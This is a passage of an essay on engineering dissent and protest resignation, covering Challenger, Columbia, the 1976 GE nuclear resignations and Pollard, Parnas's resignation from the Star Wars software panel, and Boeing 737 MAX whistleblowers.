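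Boisjoly went on sick leave that summer with post-traumatic stress and did not return to his job. Early in 1987 he sued Thiokol, in part under the False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. A federal judge in Utah dismissed the claims in 1988. Boisjoly later worked as a consulting engineer and lectured widely on engineering ethics. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He died in 2012.

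Boisjoly would probably pass Weisband and Franck's test for a protest resigner, since he had criticized his employer loudly and by name within months of leaving. But he had already told the commission what he knew, so his departure revealed nothing new. It ended his part in Thiokol's work and his career in rocketry. Markey's resolution covered both him and McDonald, so it can't explain why only McDonald recovered his position. McDonald had been a senior manager and had an obvious job to go to. Perhaps that made the difference, or perhaps Boisjoly was too distressed to go on working there.

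### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off the external fuel tank. It hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles an hour, according to a case study by NASA (2013). Film of the launch showed the strike but not the damage. Several engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

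Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the launch film, asked Wayne Hale for images of the shuttle in orbit. Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, held the necessary clearance and knew how to request them. In a passage published by Spaceflight Now, the investigators count this as the first of three requests and find at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. An engineer at a contractor made the second request. The team assessing the debris strike made the third through Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer in Houston, who sent it to a superior in the engineering department rather than to the managers running the flight.

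Shuttle managers stopped every request for pictures. They asked who had a formal requirement for them and found no one who claimed one. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003), published before the investigators reported, said that the leader of the mission management team had not known of the three requests, and that a senior official at headquarters had turned down an offer of help from an Air Force agency. The engineers did not understand the refusals, and a later NASA presentation describes "crazy rumors" among them. They needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious, but could not get them without first showing that it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that engineers again had to prove that a flight was unsafe, when normally someone has to prove that it is safe.

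On January 22 Rocha wrote an e-mail to more than a dozen NASA officials but never sent it. In it he called the decision not to seek pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and cited the posters around the site that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported, citing a NASA spokesman, that he gave a printout to one supervisor, while *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003) reports that he showed it to several. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1.

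Pictures might not have saved the crew. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, told Congress during the inquiry that nobody knew whether they would have changed the outcome. In May he said that NASA could have sent the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the astronauts if it had understood the damage early in the flight, according to CBS News.

### Was there a moment to resign?

The Rogers Commission describes a clear warning that managers overruled and then kept from their superiors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the important decisions came much earlier. Each time a booster came back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers studied the damage, found a reason to tolerate it, and slightly widened the range of damage they accepted. She calls this the normalization of deviance. On her account, the managers on January 27 were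 following their usual procedures and asking for the kind of proof they always asked for, not knowingly gambling with lives.

Much of the testimony supports her. In July 1985 NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Boisjoly himself told the commission that one of his charts gave reasons for continuing to fly, and that he was comfortable with those reasons for launches within past experience. In December 1985 McDonald suggested removing one O-ring problem from the list of open items, though he said he only meant to cut paperwork. The foam had a similar history, since it had come off on earlier flights that landed safely.

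A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If each launch had a 4 percent chance of disaster, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of 24 safe launches in a row would still be 0.96^24, or about 38 percent.

But gradual acceptance only partly explains what happened on the last night. It helps to explain why a limit of 53°F struck Mulloy and Hardy as absurd, but much less why Thiokol changed its recommendation within half an hour, on data that McDonald did not recognize as new, or why Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich about the dispute. Vaughan would say that Marshall's managers saw the dispute as a problem they had resolved at their own level, which is what Mulloy testified. That may be how it looked to them, but they were already on the phone with Aldrich, and surely should have told him that they had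 argued for two hours with the people who built the rocket.

If the commission's account is right, the moment to resign was the night of January 27, after Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Engineers who feared that the crew would die would have been justified in resigning. But resigning could have stopped the launch only if the objection reached someone with the power to halt the countdown, and a phone call to Aldrich would have done that just as well. McDonald believed that the managers had told Aldrich. Boisjoly said in 1987 that he could have done nothing more, because he had been talking to people with the power to stop the launch. An engineer who believed this would have had no reason to call Aldrich, even after resigning. A threat to resign, made on the open line, might have worked, since Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objections. The one sentence that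 Russell wishes he had spoken might also have worked, with much less sacrifice.

Vaughan's account moves the moment back to the summer of 1985, when Boisjoly wrote his memo. It is much harder to say what a resignation then would have protested, because he accepted the flights and objected that the repair was going too slowly. Thiokol had also briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings that August, so he would have had little new to tell the agency, though Congress and the public might have paid attention. Five more shuttles then flew safely before Challenger. If Boisjoly had resigned with a public warning, he would have looked wrong after each flight, and Thiokol would have lost the engineer who argued hardest against the launch on January 27.

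A person who accepts a risk a little at a time may never notice the point at which they should object. One remedy is to set a limit beforehand and treat any breach as a reason to refuse or leave. Thiokol's engineers proposed their limit less than a day before launch, which allowed Mulloy to object that it was new. If NASA had adopted it in 1985, somebody would have had to waive it in writing. Given Mulloy's six waivers, this might not have stopped the launch, but an engineer would have had a definite event to resign over.

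Rocha had more time, because Columbia was in orbit for 16 days. He was seriously worried but could not be sure of the damage, and the pictures were supposed to settle the question. Resigning on January 22 would have attracted attention, but it would also have removed him from the team studying the strike. He could still have taken the less drastic step of sending the e-mail. If the officials on his list had ignored it, going to the press or to Congress would have been justified, with or without a resignation, but he would have had to do so within days for a rescue to be possible.

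### NASA's dissent procedures

After Challenger, NASA changed its launch process so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team, and set up a confidential system for reporting safety concerns. Neither measure did much to help the Columbia engineers in 2003, whose concerns arose inside NASA after the launch. Investigators of that accident blamed, among other things, organizational barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion".

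In 2003 NASA also created an engineering and safety center, independent of the programs, to which staff can take technical concerns. (That September the members of its outside safety panel resigned together.) It also adopted a procedure for formal dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can say so and still agree to support it, or can register a dissent, which managers must then take to the next level up, as far as NASA's administrator if necessary. The procedure deals directly with what went wrong in 1986, because Reinartz could not have kept a registered dissent at his own level. It does less for someone like Rocha, who must first be willing to go over a superior's head.

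The first prominent test came in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out and decided to launch. They did not appeal or resign, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that does not show that Griffin was right, just as 24 safe flights did not show that the O-rings were sound. Griffin did, however, know who disagreed and why when he made the decision. In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its crew after engineers disagreed about its thrusters, and the administrator at the time, Bill Nelson, cited the two lost shuttles when he explained the decision.

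People spoke up in these cases, but it's hard to find out how often others still don't. Michael Ciannilli, who created NASA's program for teaching the lessons of past accidents, says staff have to feel that dissent is really welcome. He left as the agency shed 4,000 workers in 2025. Russell has been speaking to NASA's mission managers since April 2025, and he thinks they face the same pressure to launch he saw in 1986.

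## Resigning to warn the public: the General Electric engineers and David Parnas

The Challenger engineers took their objections to managers who could have stopped the launch. In 1976 three engineers at General Electric and one at the federal nuclear regulator resigned and took theirs to the public, and in 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist advising the Pentagon, did the same. Most people couldn't judge the engineering themselves, but they could believe a warning because of who gave it, or because it came with reasons that others could check without trusting the person who had resigned. All five relied on both their authority and checkable reasons, in very different proportions.

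### The General Electric engineers

Early in February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor quit General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and called in the press. According to TIME's *The San Jose Three*, Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had been responsible for many safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed devices for containing radiation. They said they would work full time for a June ballot measure to restrict nuclear power in California. Minor wrote in his resignation letter that nuclear power, like nuclear weapons, had become a serious threat to "all life on this planet".

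Their reasons were partly technical and partly political. Minor pointed to a March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which started when a worker used a candle to check for air leaks. The fire burned through cables that served several safety systems at once. "I thought we had built in overkill," Minor said. All three also objected to American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and to India's test of a nuclear explosive.

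Bridenbaugh had a narrower worry, about the Mark I containment, the structure that many General Electric reactors relied on to hold in steam and radioactive material after an accident. It is fairly small and limits pressure by forcing steam into a ring-shaped tank of water, where it condenses. In 1975 engineers realized that the design did not account for the force of air and steam rushing into that tank if a large pipe broke. Bridenbaugh told Today in 2011 that he had wanted some plants shut down while engineers finished the analysis. "GE and the utilities didn't want to do that, so I left," he said. Both sides accepted that there was something to analyze but disagreed about whether the plants should run in the meantime.

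A company spokesman replied that the three had never told management of "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. Both statements could be true if they had raised only narrow doubts at work. TIME noted that they offered no new arguments at their press conference, and that all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that tried to instill a reverence for life in its members. Bridenbaugh conceded that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. Some scientists suspected that they had timed their resignations for the campaign. The engineers had openly said they were leaving to join it, but the timing gave critics something to discuss besides the technical issues.

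### Pollard's list of faults

Robert Pollard managed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) licensing review of Indian Point, a nuclear plant on the Hudson River north of New York City. He handed in his resignation on January 13, 1976. According to an NRC press release (1976), the commission's chairman, William Anders, heard about it minutes later from Mike Wallace of CBS, who was interviewing him on film.

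Pollard said in public that Indian Point was "an accident waiting to happen". He gave his evidence in a written account dated February 6. In it, Pollard (1976), in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, listed specific faults:

- Pipes that pass through the containment wall need valves that close automatically or stay locked shut. Many at the third reactor matched none of the arrangements in the commission's own rules. Colleagues told him that they knew this, that other licensed plants were no different, and that it was too late to demand changes.
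- After an accident, water could collect inside the containment and drown valves that operators might need. The plant's owner, Consolidated Edison, proposed raising only a few of the valve motors above the expected water level.
- If a main coolant pipe broke, the escaping water could spin a pump so fast that its flywheel shattered and threw out heavy fragments.
- Cables and equipment for duplicate safety systems sat too close together.

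The last fault undermines the usual reason for duplicating systems. As an invented example, suppose each of two systems has a one in a thousand chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in a million. But if there is also a one in ten thousand chance that a single fire destroys the cables of both, the risk that both fail is about one in ten thousand, or about a hundred times higher. The Browns Ferry fire had shown that such fires happen. According to commission files that Pollard cited, an advisory subcommittee was "appalled" in 1970 by the electrical layout of the second reactor.

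The NRC replied that other staff had already examined every issue Pollard had raised so far and resolved them during the licensing review. Pollard's complaint was about how they had resolved them, so the reply did not contradict him. Anders ordered an inquiry, but one of the two officials in charge of it ran the office Pollard had just left. TIME's *Weighing the Evidence* reports that Charles Luce, the chairman of Consolidated Edison, said Indian Point had run for twelve years without harming the public. This was weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that a run of safe shuttle flights was.

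### Congress, the California vote and Fukushima

On February 18 all four engineers were due before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, chaired by Senator John Pastore. In *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called him the Senate's leading booster of atomic power. The General Electric engineers told the committee that the combined effect of so many defects made a serious accident certain, and that only the time and place were unknown. This claim is much harder to check than Pollard's point about valves, because they gave no plant, date or probability, and any bad accident would seem to confirm it. Three years later the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown. Another company had built that reactor, and the accident began with a relief valve that stuck open, which was not on Pollard's list.

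California's voters rejected the ballot measure in June by about two to one. Days earlier the state legislature had passed milder laws, one of which barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1983. Fear of the ballot measure helped produce these laws, but campaigners had started the measure before the engineers resigned, so the engineers deserve only part of the credit. In 1980 the NRC required plants to separate or shield the cables of duplicate safety systems. Pollard had asked for this at Indian Point, but the fire at Browns Ferry did far more to bring about the rule.

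In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. TIME's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* credited the three engineers with foreseeing the disaster. But Bridenbaugh told Today that, to the best of his knowledge, the flaws he had identified had been fixed at the plant, at considerable expense. The accident also differed from the one he had worried about, a violent rush of steam in the first moments after a pipe broke. At Fukushima, three reactor cores melted after cooling failed, pressure in the containments rose well past their design limits, and hydrogen leaked out and exploded.

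Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had come closer to predicting that. In 1972 he recommended that the agency stop licensing such containments, partly because a small one copes badly with hydrogen. His superior, Joseph Hendrie, mostly agreed but rejected the recommendation because it "could well mean the end of nuclear power", according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group that has posted the memos. Hendrie later told the Center for Public Integrity that rejecting a design the agency had already licensed would have disrupted more of the regulatory structure than was justified.

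After Fukushima, General Electric's *Mark I Containment Facts and The New York Times* (2011) denied that the Mark I's simpler design made it weaker. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants with Mark I or the similar Mark II containments to install reliable vents to release pressure before the containment fails. By then regulators had accepted that the design had a weakness in severe accidents. Bridenbaugh had been right about a separate problem, which the industry spent years correcting after he left.

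### Why Parnas thought the software could not be trusted

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, became known as Star Wars. Its computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check what they had hit. In May 1985 the program invited David Parnas, a software engineering specialist, to join a panel on these computers at $1,000 a day. He resigned on June 28, after the panel's first meeting, and sent eight short essays with his letter. He had spent years writing software for Navy aircraft and went on advising the Navy, so his reasons were not pacifist.

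Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, starts from the difference between software and most other engineering. Small changes in a bridge's load cause small changes in its behavior, so a bridge that holds ten tons and twenty tons will also hold fifteen. A program that handles ten targets and twenty may still crash at fifteen, because fifteen may trigger a branch nobody has tested. Nobody can test every path, either. A program with only 300 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^300 possible states, about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

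In practice, programmers make software reliable by using it and correcting it. Parnas described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix code, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Large programs contain serious errors when people first use them.
2. Programmers find enough of those errors only by testing under realistic conditions and correcting the program in use.
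3. Nobody can stage a realistic nuclear attack, and a real one might last half an hour, which leaves no time for corrections.
4. So nobody could justifiably be confident that the system would work the first time.

He also considered ways around the second premise. Mathematical proof that a program is correct worked only for programs under about 500 lines, and it required an exact statement of what the program must do, which nobody could write without knowing what the Soviet decoys would look like. He did not expect artificial intelligence to help either. At the time it often meant writing down experts' rules of thumb, and no human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, so there were no rules to write down.

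*Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985), the New York Times report that made Parnas's resignation national news, quotes him on what he considered the worst problem: "we wouldn't trust the system" even if the United States managed to build it. He allowed that the system might happen to work, but if the United States could not trust it, the country would have to keep its missiles, and nuclear weapons would not be obsolete.

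### The panel's answer

Commander James Offutt, who received Parnas's letter, conceded that current programming methods would probably not be reliable enough. He said the panel's job was to find better ones, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, a panel member who stayed, told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*) that he was not convinced either way. Others thought Parnas had made up his mind too quickly about a system nobody had designed yet.

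The remaining members reported in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group. Their *Summer Study 1985* accepts two of Parnas's main premises, that software of this size will contain errors and that only a war could test the whole system. But nobody had ever tested the whole American missile force either, and people could still trust it, as they did, because missiles fail independently. If 16 of 20 test shots hit, planners can expect roughly the same proportion in a war. The panel therefore proposed a defense made of loosely connected groups of satellites, each of which engineers could test separately. It estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 percent and judged that this was not worth the trouble. The members also faulted the contractors whose designs they had seen for treating software as something to add at the end.

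This was a serious answer, and it changed the design under discussion. Gordon (1985) reports in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that month that his criticisms also applied to decentralized software. The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent, which Pollard had also attacked at Indian Point. Groups of satellites running the same program share its bugs, and a decoy that fools one group will probably fool the rest. Having different teams write the programs would help less than one might hope. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same small missile-defense program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

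At the same hearing, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories compared the defense to the telephone network, which is more reliable than any of its parts. Parnas answered that the network had been heavily used for years and had no enemy trying to break it. Buchsbaum also said the software did not have to be perfect. This is a stronger reply, but only if the goal is more modest than Reagan's, which was to make the missiles obsolete. If the Soviet Union launched 5,000 warheads and the system stopped 90 percent of them, 500 would still arrive. Soviet planners might hesitate to attack with such uncertain results, but Americans would hardly consider the missiles obsolete. The panel had the modest goal in mind, at least for early deployments, while Parnas was responding to Reagan's.

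### The program after Parnas left

Late in 1985 Congress ordered its Office of Technology Assessment to study the program, and specifically whether the software was feasible. Parnas had resigned months earlier and may have influenced the request, though other computer scientists had raised the same doubt. He and Seitz both sat on the study's advisory panel. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) calls dependable software a formidable challenge because it is hard to test realistically. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, the office thought the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it. Supporters of the program disputed this, for example in the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*.

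The program continued for years, with less money than officials requested. Congress had already cut $400 million from the request in the year before Parnas resigned, so he did not start the cuts. By 1988 officials were planning a first phase meant only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the work toward small attacks, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the organization and gave up on space-based weapons. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described. Even with perfect software, the collapse of the Soviet Union, the cost and the undeveloped state of the weapons would probably have been enough to stop it.

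### Why people listened

The General Electric engineers drew attention partly because three insiders left together, which made them harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee. But all three belonged to the same foundation, whose classes may have influenced them, so they may not have been independent witnesses. In some ways their case got better support from Pollard, who worked for the regulator and cited its own files, than from their agreement with one another. His charges were also the easiest to check, at least for someone with access to those files and the training to read them. In practice, the people who could do so usually worked for the NRC, the agency he was accusing.

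Parnas resigned alone, when there was still little to object to. Colleagues called this hasty, but it let Congress hear the objection while the system was still on paper. He also relied on his authority, writing that he was not a modest man and that he could not build the system even with every resource he wanted. His record of weapons work made it difficult to call him a pacifist, and Kanakia, in *Who Speaks for Science?*, reports the historian Rebecca Slayton's view that computer experts had gained enough standing by the 1980s for such a resignation to reach the front page. He lost less by protesting than the General Electric engineers, who gave up well-paid careers. He lost the panel's fee, but in a Peace Magazine interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts and had not.

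Parnas's central point could be assessed without files or special training, unlike Pollard's point about valves. Any senator could ask how the Pentagon planned to test the system, and the panel Parnas had left agreed with him that nobody could test all of it short of a war. Experts still disagreed. *Speaking as scientists* compares physicists, who reached some agreement about Star Wars by appealing to natural laws, with computer professionals, who never did. Parnas had expected this, and told Offutt in his resignation letter that Offutt would certainly find software experts who disagreed.

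## Knowing enough to resign: Boeing engineers and the 737 MAX

Parnas could object to Star Wars early because he could see the whole problem on paper, but most engineers on Boeing's 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner dating from the 1960s, saw only part of theirs. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Nobody at Boeing or its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had publicly resigned to warn of the danger. One engineer had left Boeing over the design in 2015, but he told the public why only after the crashes. Some of the people involved seem not to have known enough to resign.

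### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and their position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

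Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers. It required both a high g-force and a high angle of attack, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, because the plane did not handle well enough near a stall to win approval. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition, so a single faulty sensor could now set MCAS off. It could also activate again seconds after the pilots had corrected it. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Boeing did not analyze how the enlarged system might fail, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

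Boeing also wanted airlines to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required that training, and Southwest had firm orders for 200. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead.

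### Who knew what

The FAA lets manufacturers' own staff do much of its checking. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also the work of Democratic staff, about 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and the agency had 25 engineers and project managers to oversee them. Knowledge of MCAS was spread unevenly among these authorized representatives, their colleagues and the FAA:

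- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The finding appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew of it, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
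- In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Boeing's test pilots discounted these concerns, and the FAA did not hear of them.
- Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the enlarged version. He later told House investigators that he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how long the test pilot had taken to respond.
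- Hours after that approval, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the enlarged version until after the Lion Air crash.
- Airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

### Curtis Ewbank leaves and returns

Curtis Ewbank's job at Boeing involved studying past crashes to make new cockpits safer. He wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a system already on Boeing's 787 that calculates the plane's speed independently and helps expose faulty sensors. According to his later complaint, reported by CNN (2019), a chief test pilot of the MAX and other engineers also wanted to study it. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

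Ewbank quit in 2015. In a June 2020 letter to the Senate, he said that he had left in protest and that his manager had told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Gates also reports, in *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*, that Boeing said it does not comment on the substance of internal complaints. Internal emails from 2013 confirm that an engineer raised synthetic airspeed, but the account of the manager's remark comes from Ewbank's memory, five years after he quit and after both crashes.

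Ewbank's resignation was quiet by Weisband and Franck's test, because the public first heard his reasons in October 2019, long after their two-year window had closed. A public warning in 2015 would have been fairly weak. He could have said that Boeing had refused an optional safety system, but the older 737s lacked it too, and the rules did not require it. He had taken part in discussions related to MCAS, but the version involved in the crashes did not exist until 2016. He did know that in 2014, after he and a colleague found five incidents that seemed relevant to a European regulator's inquiry about the 737's automatic throttle, managers decided not to pass them on. Ewbank himself says that this "may not be completely unethical".

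Ewbank's departure also meant that an engineer who worried about bad sensor data was not there when Boeing enlarged MCAS. Hirschman feared this kind of loss when the people who care most leave first. But managers who had rejected Ewbank's earlier proposals might have rejected his advice on MCAS too.

Ewbank returned to Boeing in 2018 to work on a different airliner, the 777X. After the Lion Air crash he began drafting an ethics complaint, and he submitted it internally on April 29, 2019, seven weeks after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Gates, Miletich and Kamb made it public that October in the Seattle Times. Boeing then put him on leave, and by December 2021 he had left the company again.

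### Retirements, and staff who stayed

Ed Pierson, a former naval officer, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. In June 2018 he e-mailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program, that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. He has said that the factory had overworked staff, too few electricians and inspectors, and a backlog of unfinished planes. Pierson says that when they met in July, he told Campbell the military would halt production over such problems, and that Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson retired that year, wrote to Boeing's leaders after the Lion Air crash, and testified to Congress in December 2019.

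Pierson's warning concerned workmanship, not MCAS, and investigators disagree about whether workmanship contributed to the crashes. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane was a replacement that a repair shop in Florida had rebuilt. Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults from the factory for the second crash, while American investigators thought that something, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. Pierson also counted 13 other safety incidents on new MAX planes before the FAA grounded them, but that number is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for other new airliners.

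Five other engineers gave the Senate committee accounts of their own:

| Engineer | Objection | Whom they told | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Collins, FAA | Debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable | An FAA safety review, 2016–17; the House committee, December 2019 | Retired July 2018 |
| Joe Jacobsen, FAA | MCAS relied on one sensor | Three FAA managers, after the Lion Air crash; a victim's parents, February 2021 | Retired March 2021 |
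| Michael Dostert, FAA | Managers favored industry over their own safety engineers | The Transportation Department's inspector general, July 2020 | Still at the FAA in December 2021 |
| Martin Bickeboeller, Boeing | Suppliers' parts for the 787 broke Boeing's and the FAA's rules | Boeing, from 2009; the FAA, 2014 and 2021 | Still at Boeing in December 2021 |
| Richard Kucera, GE Aviation | GE made him responsible for engines that he inspected for the FAA | GE, March 2021; the Senate committee, October 2021 | Had left GE by December 2021 |

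Pierson, Collins and Jacobsen all criticized Boeing or the FAA by name within two years of leaving, so they would meet the timing requirement in Weisband and Franck's test. But the Senate Commerce Committee lists all three as retired, and Ewbank is the only person it quotes as having left in protest. Speaking out soon after retiring does not show that they left because of their objections.

Bickeboeller and Kucera show how objecting could harm the career of someone who stayed. Boeing took Bickeboeller off the 787 before the plane won its production certificate in August 2011, and gave him poor evaluations. He regards both as retaliation. The FAA later upheld his 2014 complaint, and by late 2021 Boeing had stopped delivering 787s because of manufacturing defects, some of them in parts from the suppliers he had named. In 2021, after Kucera found 20 to 30 discrepancies in an engine for the 777X,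 GE threatened to dismiss him and put him on a "coaching plan". Congress had already extended whistleblower protection to staff at aircraft manufacturers. Retaliation claims can also take years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina, retired in 2017 and was still giving evidence in his case against the company when he died by suicide in March 2024.

### Why nobody resigned in public

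If divided knowledge is the explanation, the people who might have resigned must have lacked some fact that would have changed their minds. Teal fits this well, if his account is accurate, and so do the FAA's specialists. Jacobsen estimated that six to eight experienced engineers at the agency would have spotted the flaw if Boeing had briefed them on the design.

The explanation works less well for the authorized representative who objected in June 2016. Faulty readings and repeated activation come close to describing both accidents. After the same test flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is roughly what happened. These people had the important facts but disagreed about how well pilots would cope.

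Someone is also more likely than one might think to know all the facts, even when they are spread among many people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that four facts together show a design to be dangerous, and that each of 20 engineers has an even chance of knowing each fact. Any one engineer then has a one in 16 chance of knowing all four, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 72 percent. Most of that engineer's colleagues will know less and be less worried, and the engineer may take their calm as evidence that the design is safe.

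The months between the crashes are a better test. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, and specialists at the FAA learned that it relied on one sensor. Jacobsen raised this with three managers within days of finding out. Ewbank, who had already left once over the plane's design, was drafting his complaint. More than four months passed before the second crash, and nobody resigned in public. Many presumably expected Boeing to finish its software fix in time.

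The rudder cable dispute is another test, because the objectors had all the facts. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, advised that the MAX's design did not adequately protect the cable from engine debris. Senior management overruled them and certified the plane. None of the 18 seems to have resigned publicly, although as federal employees they already had whistleblower protection. Such engine failures are rare, and no MAX has crashed because of one, so the officials may reasonably have thought the matter too small to resign over.

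Some evidence supports other explanations. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorized representatives, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later survey of FAA employees, 34 percent of respondents named fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting safety issues, and 49 percent believed that concerns would not be addressed. Fear probably kept some people quiet, but these surveys were about reporting problems, and resigning is a much bigger step. Someone who expects a complaint to be ignored might be more inclined to leave, as Ewbank was.

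The evidence about pay is weaker. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight as thanks for keeping to the schedule, but this doesn't explain why engineers without such rewards stayed. Loyalty in Hirschman's sense fits Bickeboeller, who joined Boeing in 1987 and kept complaining from inside, but not people who raised a concern once and dropped it.

Trust in other people's checks seems to explain the most. Teal told investigators that he relied on his engineers. The representative's concerns conflicted with the test pilots' judgment, and the FAA relied on the representatives. Each could believe that someone better placed had looked at the problem. This trust also makes divided knowledge more dangerous, because people who think a colleague has checked the rest have little reason to look into it themselves. To resign publicly, someone would have had to reject the judgment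 of several groups of specialists about a plane that the FAA had approved.

### The law, the prosecution and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve manufacturers' representatives individually, and bars the agency from delegating certification of critical safety features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The Senate committee credits Ewbank, Pierson, Collins, Dostert and Bickeboeller with shaping its approach to drafting the law, and The Herald's *Whistleblower report* says that testimony from Ewbank, Pierson, Collins and Jacobsen helped get the reform through Congress. The committee has reason to praise its own witnesses, and after 346 deaths and several official investigations, Congress would surely have passed some law without them. But the law's protection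 for manufacturers' staff addresses a problem that Bickeboeller and others had experienced and described.

The outcome on cockpit alerts, Ewbank's main subject, was mixed. The law gave Boeing two years to certify any remaining models without modern alerting systems. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived in December 2022, and Congress waived it. In return, Boeing had to add an independent check on angle of attack across the MAX fleet and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. These changes were close to what Ewbank had recommended.

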